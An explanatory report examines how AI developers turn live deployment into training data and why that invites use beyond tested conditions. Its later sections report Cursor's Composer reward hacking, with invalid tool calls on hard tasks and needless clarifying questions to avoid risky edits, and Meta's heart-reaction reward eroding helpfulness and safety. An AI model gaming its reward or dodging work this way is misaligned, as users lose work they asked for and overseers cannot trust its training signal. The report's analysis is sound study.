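# When deployment doubles as data collection: incentives to expand AI use beyond tested conditions

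## What counts as tested use, and how use produces data

A company that runs a chatbot, a coding assistant or a driver-assistance system can record inputs, outputs, ratings, corrections and outcomes from live use. It can search these records, called *deployment data*, for faults and train the next version on them. The data tend to be most useful where the system has been tested least. This gives the company a reason to permit use in untested conditions, with users and bystanders bearing part of the risk.

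Suppose a developer tests a coding agent, a program that reads, edits and runs software on a user's behalf, on small projects of a few thousand lines. It works well, so the developer offers it to everyone, including engineers who maintain payment systems or hospital scheduling software. The agent may work on those systems too, but nobody has measured whether it does. Every session also leaves a record. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, says it may collect the code that users show its Copilot assistant, the suggestions they accept or modify, file names, repository structure, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Since April 24, 2026, it has trained on this data from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but not on data from business accounts or enterprise-owned repositories. Data from a freelancer's work on a production system may still be used, because GitHub's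 *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) rules out training on the stored contents of private repositories, but not on the prompts and snippets that a session inside one produces.

### Where tested use ends

The *validated regime* of a system is the set of users, tasks and conditions in which someone has tested it and found the results acceptable. For the coding agent above, that means small projects. Engineers have an older and narrower term, the *operational design domain*. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from the automotive standard SAE J3016, which defines the term as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". This definition concerns design rather than testing, so a car designed for rain but tested only in sunshine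 has an operational design domain wider than its validated regime.

For a car, both have fairly clear limits. Standardland's *ODD*, another glossary entry, gives two examples. One is a feature that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather. The other is a driverless vehicle that stays within a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. An inspector could check all of these conditions. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must itself detect when the conditions no longer hold, then hand control back to a driver or bring itself to a state of minimal risk. If the developer cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions, the guidance calls for restricting them further.

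Even a clear boundary around the tested conditions doesn't specify how often each condition occurs within it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. At roughly the real German ratio of three dogs to four cats, accuracy is 90.7 percent. A guarantee of 90 percent would therefore hold for German pets in general but fail for a kennel. Similarly, a product can move outside the use it was validated for, without any new feature or permission, because its mix of customers changes.

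A general assistant has no comparable boundary around its tested uses. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a general model has so many possible applications that its risk is intractable to assess unless someone defines where it is meant to operate. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended application that also covers who uses the system, whom it affects and through which interface. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers on skin tones poorly represented in its training data, and labeling the application "human health" would hide that.

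An agent that handles hard problems in tests may still fail at easier ones nearby. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" for this reason. It also reports an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) tries to mark the limits of tested use by defining an operational envelope for business agents. The envelope includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must hold in every run and the regulations that apply to its decisions. This suits an agent that processes invoices, because its owner can list its permissions. It helps less with a coding agent, because the same permission to edit files can cover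 both a student's exercise and a bank's ledger. These uses differ in the size of the codebase, the age of the code, the quality of the tests and the number of people who depend on the result. Unless the developer writes down limits on these factors, it can expand the agent's use without making a visible decision to do so.

### Three uses of one log

Developers put deployment data to three uses, and these do not benefit the same people.

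Data from use can help judge whether a system is safe. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, point out that testing before release happens mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. Monitoring after release can confirm that the system works as expected, catch outputs that nobody foresaw and find unexpected consequences of putting it into a new setting. The public benefits if somebody acts on the findings.

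Developers can also use interaction data to train their models. GitHub reports that after it added interaction data from Microsoft employees to its training mix, users accepted the model's suggestions more often in several programming languages. Users get a better assistant, but the developer owns the improvement and can sell it.

Developers also use the data to make commercial decisions, because they often can't predict what customers want. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, report that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested on its experimentation platform improved the measure they were meant to improve. In one experiment on Bing, the company added extra links to advertisements. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement got worse. The team then showed fewer advertisements per search to offset the space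 the links took up, and kept a gain of tens of millions of dollars a year with no net effect on users.

In practice, companies often use one log for several of these purposes. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked users of its Claude models for permission to use their chats and coding sessions to improve both its models and its detection of scams and abuse. It keeps the data for five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days otherwise. Users cannot agree to five-year retention for abuse detection alone. Both purposes may be sincere, but bundling them makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the data collection is needed for safety. Rao and colleagues likewise write that monitoring results can inform system design and speed up innovation, which they count as a benefit.

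### The basic terms

In machine learning a *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. "Turn on the heating below 19 degrees" is the policy of a simple thermostat. The policy of a language model is the whole trained network, which takes in a prompt and produces a reply. (Laws and company policies are "rules" in what follows, to keep the two apart.)

An *agent trajectory* is the recorded sequence of an agent's observations, actions and results on one task. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a login page might open two files, change one, run the tests, read an error message, change the other file and pass the tests. The trajectory includes the unsuccessful first attempt as well as the repair, so it contains more information than a rating but is messier. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) describes personal agents that gather trajectories during the day and update themselves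 while the user is away. Raw trajectories make poor training examples, so a second model rewrites the flawed ones into corrected demonstrations, and the system replays these to check that they work before learning from them. A later, reward-based training stage also uses the original trajectories. In a practice environment, an agent can attempt the same task many times and get feedback on each attempt, but a live task comes only once. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) therefore assumes a single piece of user feedback per live task and has the agent generate further attempts when it is idle, which no user evaluates.

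Data is *on-policy* when it was produced by the same version of the model that is being trained or evaluated. A learner driver uses on-policy data when she reviews her own mistakes from this morning rather than her brother's. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that their company, Cursor, keeps the cycle from use to update short partly because older data makes training harder and raises the chance of overshooting. A log therefore loses some of its value each time the model changes, so the developer needs a continuing supply of use rather than one large collection.

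*Exploration* means acting in a way whose result is uncertain, partly to learn the result. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the simplest version. A news site shows randomly chosen articles to a small fraction of its visitors, say one in twenty, and shows everyone else the article that has drawn the most clicks so far. The site needs some exploration because it gets no feedback on articles it doesn't show, but some visitors see a less interesting page as a result. Li and colleagues measure this loss as *regret*, which is the average number of clicks the best choices would have earned minus the average number the site's actual choices earn.

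A developer can explore even when its system does not. The coding agent may always pick the edit it rates best, with no randomness, but its developer is still exploring when it opens the agent to hospital software to find out how well it works there. The regret from that exploration can come from faults in the hospital's software rather than from lost clicks.

*Exposure* is the number of people or uses subject to a system's possible failures, weighted by how bad those failures are. If a car fails dangerously once in a million trips, a single test car making 10,000 trips a year has about a one percent chance of such a failure that year. A million cars making two trips a day will produce about two failures daily. *Deploying AI*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, makes the same point about odd objects on the road. Each is unlikely, but once millions of cars are driving, someone is almost certain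 to encounter some of them. Because exposure also depends on severity, one agent with permission to delete a customer database creates more exposure than a thousand clumsy sentences in draft emails.

### From web pages to cars to language models

Learning from live use became routine on websites. Google's engineers ran their first A/B test, a comparison of two versions of a page on real visitors, in 2000 to decide how many search results to put on a page, according to The Conversation's *A/B testing*. Ten years later, Li and colleagues had a system that adjusted its choices as clicks came in, rather than comparing two fixed versions. On records of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, their method drew 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignored who the visitor was. In both cases, a wrong guess meant that some visitors saw a slightly worse page. Kohavi and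 Longbotham nevertheless recommend starting an experiment on a small percentage of users, to catch egregious errors before half the traffic sees the new version.

During the 2010s, carmakers, most famously Tesla, took up the practice with fleets of connected vehicles that could send driving data back to the company. The method resembled the website's, but a failure could now injure people, including people outside the car who had never agreed to take part.

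*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT language models largely on prompts that customers had typed into a trial interface. The safeguards were considerable by later standards. OpenAI repeatedly notified customers that their data might be used, took at most 200 prompts per user, filtered out personal details, and excluded data from customers' working products. Forty hired contractors, not the users, supplied the demonstrations and ratings. For comparison, OpenAI also trained a model on each of two large public collections of language tasks. On customers' prompts, InstructGPT beat a shared baseline in 73.4 percent of comparisons, while the other two models beat it in 26.8 and 29.8 percent. Some of that gap comes from the training method. The test also favored a model trained on similar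 prompts, though paying customers would go on to send prompts of that kind.

In November 2022 OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free research preview "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". It especially wanted reports of harmful outputs and of risks it did not yet know about. Later research has tried to train models without hired raters. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, comparing the model's original reply with what the model would have written had it already seen that message. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extracts reusable knowledge from trajectories that accumulate during normal use. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems that learn from rewards, argues that a developer who largely ignores the feedback available after release is leaving "performance on the table indefinitely".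 In the four years between the InstructGPT paper and GitHub's new terms, the source of training feedback began to shift from contractors to customers. OpenAI had shown its InstructGPT customers a recurring notice, while GitHub relies on a default setting that individual users have to switch off.

### The question in its exact form

None of this proves that firms deploy AI in order to collect data. They release AI products because customers pay for them, and would do so even if they recorded nothing. Competition also encourages release, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. The questions are therefore whether a developer permits a wider range of uses when it keeps deployment data than it would if it kept none, whether the additional uses fall outside the validated regime, and who bears the harm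 when the system fails there.

Nobody observes A directly, so the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The ChatGPT preview is informative because it was free and OpenAI named feedback as a purpose. But OpenAI may also have wanted publicity or a lead over rivals, and might have made the same release for those reasons alone.

A wider B would not always be a fault. A developer that records what happens can notice a failure and withdraw a feature sooner, which is a fair reason to permit somewhat more uses. But this reason holds only to the extent that the developer uses the log to judge safety and acts on what it finds. If the extra uses are attractive chiefly as training material, the developer gets most of the benefit, while an engineer's employer, a patient or a pedestrian may bear the harm from failures.

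## Why live use teaches what tests cannot

Testing before release involves few people outside the company, but deployment data is valuable because testing can't teach a developer everything that live use does. Testing falls short because old records can't show how an untried action would have turned out, small errors lead a system into situations missing from its training data, simulated users behave differently from real ones, and rare conditions seldom come up in tests.

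### Judging new actions from old records

Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant answers 99 percent of complaints by sending a form and the other 1 percent by refunding the customer at once. The shop has a year of logs and wants to know how a new version that always refunds at once would do. Statisticians call this problem *off-policy evaluation*: estimating a new policy's results from records that an old policy produced. The basic method, inverse propensity scoring, estimates the new policy's average result as

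V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where n is the number of recorded cases, xᵢ is the situation in case i, aᵢ is the action the old policy took and rᵢ is how well it turned out. π₀(a | x) is the old policy's probability of taking action a in situation x, and π(a | x) is the new policy's. The ratio gives a recorded action more weight if the new policy would take it more often.

The estimate is right on average only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take in the same situation. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) states this overlap condition. If the old assistant never gave an immediate refund, the logs contain no such case to reweight, and another year of logs from that assistant wouldn't help.

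Even with overlap, the estimate can be very imprecise. Say an immediate refund settles the complaint half the time. The new policy always refunds and the old one did so 1 percent of the time, so each recorded refund gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. A recorded case then contributes 100 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.5, which is correct, but the variance is 100² × 0.005 − 0.5² = 49.75. If the shop simply tried the refund, the variance per case would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Judging the action from logs therefore takes about 200 times as many cases as trying it. For a standard error of five percentage points, the shop needs 100 trials or 19,900 records. (If the old assistant chose whom to refund purely at random, the shop could average just the refunded cases and manage with about 10,000 records.)

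A common remedy is to cap the weights, as *Double Clipping* (2023) describes. With a cap of 10, the variance in this example falls to about 0.5, but the estimate for the refund averages 0.05 when the true value is 0.5. More records don't always help either. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) gives an example in which throwing away some of one old policy's records makes the estimate more precise.

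The developer can also have each deployed policy take every action with some minimum probability. *Double Clipping* explains that too much randomness makes the product worse for its users, while too little makes the estimates unreliable. Companies often choose very little randomness. *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing* (2023) reports that pricing policies typically randomize so little that methods based on these weights don't work.

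The problem is worse for language models. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same estimator to people's ratings of model outputs and warns of high variance when the old and new models differ. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or word fragments. If the new model is 5 percent more likely than the old one to produce each token in a 200-token reply, the weight on that reply is about 17,000.

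All of this supports trying an action, which a developer can sometimes do in a test. The shop can test whether the refund reaches the right account, but it needs real customers to find out whether they are satisfied with it.

### Errors that lead to further errors

An agent takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying an expert and, in situations the expert meets, has a small probability ε of departing from the expert's choice at each step. After its first mistake it may be halfway out of its lane, where the expert never was, and it may then err at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps, so the average number of spoiled steps can reach T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online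 Learning*, credit this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and add that it is tight, meaning that on some tasks the learner does this badly.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), makes the cost grow in proportion to T instead. It first trains the learner on the expert's demonstrations. It then lets the learner act, records the states it reaches and asks the expert what to do in each. It adds the answers to all the earlier data, retrains and repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length of the task, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the states the learners visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a task of 100 steps and u equal to 1, the main term is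 0.1, compared with 10 for plain imitation. Doubling the task's length raises these figures to 0.2 and 40.

The developer gets the better bound only by letting an imperfect policy act, because the expert alone would never reach the states that need labels. The expert must also be able to recover from the policy's errors. If one error can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. An expert can steer a drifting car back into its lane but cannot restore a deleted database that had no backup. The guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible errors, which may do the most harm.

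Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. A system can learn from its own mistakes without live use as long as the practice environment reproduces the situations it will meet.

### Simulated users are too cooperative

Developers can simulate physical hazards fairly well. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds street scenes from real driving logs and adds virtual road users, including pedestrians who emerge from behind an obstacle. After five rounds of training, one driving model avoided a collision in 58 percent of tests, up from 26 percent, and another did so in 77 percent, up from 39 percent. On a full-size vehicle, the second model passed safely in four of five trials, up from one of five, with no additional real-world training. Both models still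 collided often, and the approach suits hazards that an engineer can describe. But the results show that training a model to handle rare physical events doesn't always require live data.

People are harder to simulate. Developers often test agents against a second language model that plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulators were too uniform and cooperative, gave all their details at the start, and quietly changed course instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 dates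 from 2025, and newer models may do better, but outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They also brought out different failures than real people did, and were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A developer that relies on simulated customers could fix the wrong faults and miss ones that affect particular groups. Cursor cites the difficulty of simulating users as a reason to train its coding assistant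 on real ones.

Both studies used real people without releasing anything to the public, and a developer could do the same. But recruited participants cost money, and they act out tasks someone else wrote, with less at stake than a customer whose own flight booking is wrong.

### Conditions that seldom come up

Recruiting more testers doesn't help much with rare conditions. A small test will probably miss a condition that comes up every day in a widely used product, just as it would probably miss the fault in the car that fails once in a million trips.

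Testers can add a rare case only if they think of it. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) sent a robot through a library for ten days to photograph shelves and identify the books on them. People had to step in 26 times, including 12 times on a single day, when the robot reached shelves three levels high instead of the usual seven. The researchers suspect that the low shelves made its laser readings noisier. A test plan could easily leave out something as ordinary as a short bookshelf.

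### Why the value gathers at the edge

Live data is worth most where a system has little experience, and a standard statistical model shows how large the difference can be. Treat the system's success rate in some condition as an unknown number between 0 and 1, and describe the developer's beliefs about it with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Beta(1, 1) treats every success rate as equally likely. Each success then adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. The variance, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is

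ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1))

and one more trial cuts it, on average, by a fraction 1/(a + b + 1) of its current size.

In a condition that nobody has tried, the variance of the developer's estimate of the success rate starts at 1/12, or 0.083. A single trial lowers it by about 0.028, to 1/18, or 0.056, whether the system succeeds or fails. In a condition with 10,000 past trials and 99 percent success, the variance is already about one millionth, and one more trial lowers it by about one ten-billionth. By this measure, the developer learns nearly 300 million times as much from the first trial in the new condition.

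The advantage fades quickly. After 100 trials in the new condition, half of them successful, one more trial cuts the variance by about 0.00002, less than a thousandth of the reduction from the first trial. A small trial is therefore enough to learn most of what there is to know about the overall success rate, and nothing in the model justifies opening the new condition to everyone at once. Learning about rare and severe failures takes many more trials. The model also leaves out demand. A developer gains little from knowing how its product performs in a condition no customer cares about.

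Grannen and colleagues apply similar reasoning when they recommend choosing tasks near the limit of what the robot and its model can do. If a task is too easy, the model learns little from it. If it is too hard, people have to label the data and rescue the robot so often that the process no longer runs by itself. The data is therefore most useful a short way outside familiar conditions. A misread title in a library does little harm, but the researchers also suggest hospitals, where the model could learn to read handwritten prescriptions and expiry dates, and a misreading could injure a patient.

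### What robots have gained

In the library, deployment data raised the model's accuracy at identifying books from 32 to 72 percent. Most of the gain came from the first 1.5 hours of collection, about 1,350 images, after which more data added little. The same training also improved the model's reading of difficult English text from other sources, from 24.8 to 46.6 percent. The researchers could check the model's answers against the library's catalog, which saved the cost of hiring labelers. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) finds that learning from deployment works best where success is easy to detect. Early large-scale projects therefore concentrated on grasping, because a robot can detect on its own whether it is holding something.

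In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared policy for 16 robots on eight tasks, from restocking shelves to mixing cocktails. A policy trained on human demonstrations scored 0.76 on average. Reinforcement learning on a larger stock of existing data, including failures, raised the average to 0.88, and about 60 robot-hours of new practice then raised it to 0.95. This last gain comes closest to isolating the value of fresh experience, and most of it came from tasks lasting three to five minutes, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. That fits the theory of compounding errors, since an early error has more time to spoil the rest of a long task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety while the robots act.

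*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that mean success across five tasks rose from 81.0 to 97.3 percent, using up to 96 robots and no new human demonstrations. But training on a small amount of data can do harm. On packing a phone into its box, the policy began at 79.2 percent. Training with 96 robots raised this to 98.3 percent and training with 16 raised it to 86.7 percent, but training with eight lowered it. The choice of data also mattered. The method trains more often on past successes that resemble recent failures. When the researchers drew successes at random instead, the 16-robot policy reached only 64.2 percent, well below its starting rate. For a developer, this means that a larger fleet can produce better data per robot as well as more data.

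Both fleets worked on prepared tasks with operators present, and in the 96-robot study the operators labeled every outcome and reset the scene. The results measure what practice on real machines adds. Customer use would bring more variety but less reliable labels.

### What language models have gained

Chatbots rarely get a clear signal that they have succeeded, and researchers disagree about how useful users' remarks are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the content of follow-up messages helped models on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that much of the problem is how the value of feedback is measured. In 1,000 real cases where a user had signaled a problem with a reply, they had models revise the reply with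 and without that feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the feedback and 70 percent without it, and a small model in 53 percent with it and 26 percent without.

Automatic judges often missed the improvement. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. A developer that relies on such judges would underrate user feedback. The fix rates are also uncertain, because another model decided whether each revision had addressed the feedback, and on real conversations it often disagreed with human checkers.

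Those experiments revised single replies, whereas retraining a model on user conversations has so far produced smaller gains. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports that training on 14,000 real conversations raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on that test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard math and coding prompts. The conversations were with older OpenAI models rather than the models being trained, which may have limited the benefit.

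*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* shows how much a model can gain from its own experience. The model writes down lessons from its own trajectories, and the developer then trains it to behave, without seeing the lessons, like a copy that can read them. A small model playing Frozen Lake, a text game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, won 7.3 percent of games at first. It won 31.1 percent after training on lessons from its own games, but only 22.7 percent after training on lessons from a larger model's games. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, another model went from 7.5 to 21.4 percent with written lessons, but only to 7.8 percent with the raw trajectories. The experiments covered only these two games and involved no live users, so they provide little evidence about the value of a real customer's session.

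An agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent a memory where it recorded a rule after each banking request from a simulated customer. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it received the correct solution after each failure. However, the agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so part of the second gain came from remembering answers. The feedback was always accurate, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

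### Polite users and disappearing failures

Real feedback is often wrong, partly because people tend to be polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small language models every night on the attempts a judge had accepted, and compared several judges, including one that read simulated users' reactions. In one experiment, the customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80 percent of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a shopping experiment where users knew the outcome, one version of the judge mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of five models collapsed. Across 97 two-week runs, models whose training material contained more failures ended up worse (rank correlation −0.81).

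The models were tiny by current standards and the users were simulated, so these percentages may not carry over to commercial products. But many real users can't see the outcome either. A patient may thank a medical chatbot long before anyone knows whether its advice was right. Users may be least able to judge results in specialized work that is new to the system, which is also where the developer has the fewest tests.

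Another difficulty is that robots produce fewer useful failures as they improve. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, a skeptical blog post, estimates that robots must succeed 97 to 99.9 percent of the time to do useful work in most real settings. In 1,000 attempts, a robot with a 90 percent success rate produces 100 failures to learn from, while one with a 99.9 percent rate produces only one. Companies usually reach such rates by narrowing the task, which also removes most of the novelty. The post makes exceptions for self-driving, where a single task is valuable enough to justify collecting ever more of the same data, and for homes, where new situations keep arising.

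It suggests two remedies. A company can find an environment with a steady variety of tasks, or it can employ a team to invent new tasks and try them out. The company has to pay the team, whereas customers who use the product in new conditions may pay the company while producing data for it.

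## How user interactions become updates to a model

Cursor can use customers' interactions with Composer, its coding agent, to produce a new version in about five hours. The company has described the process in some detail, including two ways it went wrong.

### From a coding session to a new version

The cycle starts when Cursor deploys a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model. Software in the user's editor records how people respond to the agent's work. Jackson and colleagues write that in each cycle Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and condenses them into rewards, numbers that rate what the model did. Cursor then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated behavior more likely. It tests the adjusted model on a set of tests that includes its own CursorBench, and releases it if no important score has dropped. In the next cycle, Cursor collects responses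 to the new checkpoint.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less often, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor doesn't say how many people took part or what the starting rates were, so it's hard to judge how much users would notice the changes. A user may also keep a faulty edit because the fault hasn't shown up yet.

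The speed of the update cycle makes this worse. Users currently respond to a suggested edit within an hour, soon enough to inform the next update, but a security hole might be found only after a week. By then Cursor could have replaced the checkpoint that introduced it more than 30 times. Each checkpoint is also a slightly different system, validated only for the conditions covered by the tests it has just passed.

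Cursor first used the method on Tab, a simpler model that predicts a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets zero if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

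0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The model learns this by varying its behavior and seeing what users accept. The update follows the policy gradient theorem, which in its standard form is

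∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J for its average reward, s for the state of the user's code and a for the model's action. R is the reward for that action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes it. The formula makes actions that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative reward less likely. It averages over the current model's actions, so Cursor has to send each new version to users before it can calculate the next step. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

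The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users mainly gained by seeing fewer unwanted suggestions. An unwanted suggestion from Tab briefly distracts a programmer, but Composer edits files and runs commands, so the same kind of trial and error exposes users to more risk.

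Tencent, the Chinese technology company, trains its coding model on programmers' corrections instead of rewards. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes a system that records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. It waits until the programmer has finished working in that gap, then takes whatever code is there as the answer the model should have given. A second model trims this to a length that a user could check in seconds. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. A correction contains more information than a rejection because it shows what the programmer wanted. But *Echo* treats the final code as verified because the programmer is responsible for it, and that code can still contain bugs.

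The training data came from developers at Tencent Cloud, and the improvement carried over to external users. So a large company can learn a good deal from its own staff before collecting data from customers, at least for code completion.

### How Composer scored well by doing less

*Reward hacking* means that a model scores well on its training signal without doing what the developer wanted the signal to measure. Cursor describes two cases in which Composer avoided a penalty by not attempting the work.

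Composer reads files and runs commands by writing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. If the reward were 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, for example, a genuine attempt at a task with a 20 percent chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a discarded example would contribute zero. Training therefore discouraged genuine attempts at hard tasks but not invalid calls, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

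The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so when an edit was risky, the model could avoid a penalty by only asking a question. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage unnecessary ones. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen precipitously if they had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

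Tab's reward for doing nothing is also zero, which works well because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for a change, so zero is too high a reward for not making it.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, since a model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects responses, converts them into signals or calculates rewards. But they argue that a model is less likely to get away with cheating, because real users want their work done and are less forgiving than a simulation, where cheating just earns a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack therefore alerts Cursor to a flaw in its training system.

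This is plausible for Cursor's two cases, since a user can see that a task remains undone or that the agent keeps asking questions. But Cursor credits its own monitoring with catching the second case and doesn't say that users complained. As Jackson and colleagues state, the argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". That condition fails if users can't see what went wrong. An agent might repair a login page in a way that lets anyone reset anyone else's password, and the user would keep the edit because the page works.

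The simulated customers who thanked an agent for failed attempts in Kongsilp's experiments were in the same position. Kongsilp also tested a more cautious judge, which first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict and ignores vague or merely polite replies. Better filtering can remove misleading reactions, but it can't supply information the user never had. In the shopping experiment, where users did know the outcome, four of five models trained this way stayed close for two weeks to models trained on the true results. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 the models had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work.

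### Optimizing for hearts

Users can also reward a behavior they plainly see, even though it makes the product worse. Meta encountered this when it trained a chatbot on Love Reactions, the heart emojis that Meta AI users can leave on a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. A ten-percentage-point rise in a new user's rate of hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up ratings.

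Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, adjusted the mix so that 10 percent had hearts, and trained a *reward model* to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users. Meta could therefore estimate how users would react to a new version before releasing it.

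The team then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's open model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, as scored by two other reward models. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate chatbot received 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one 28 percent more.

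Because hearts are rare, the 28 percent gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The moderate version's gain is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

The side effects grew with the weight on hearts. The average helpfulness score fell by 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one, and both scored somewhat lower on safety. Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety tended to conflict, partly because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even when the refusal is right. Filtering such cases out of the reward model's training data helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety score.

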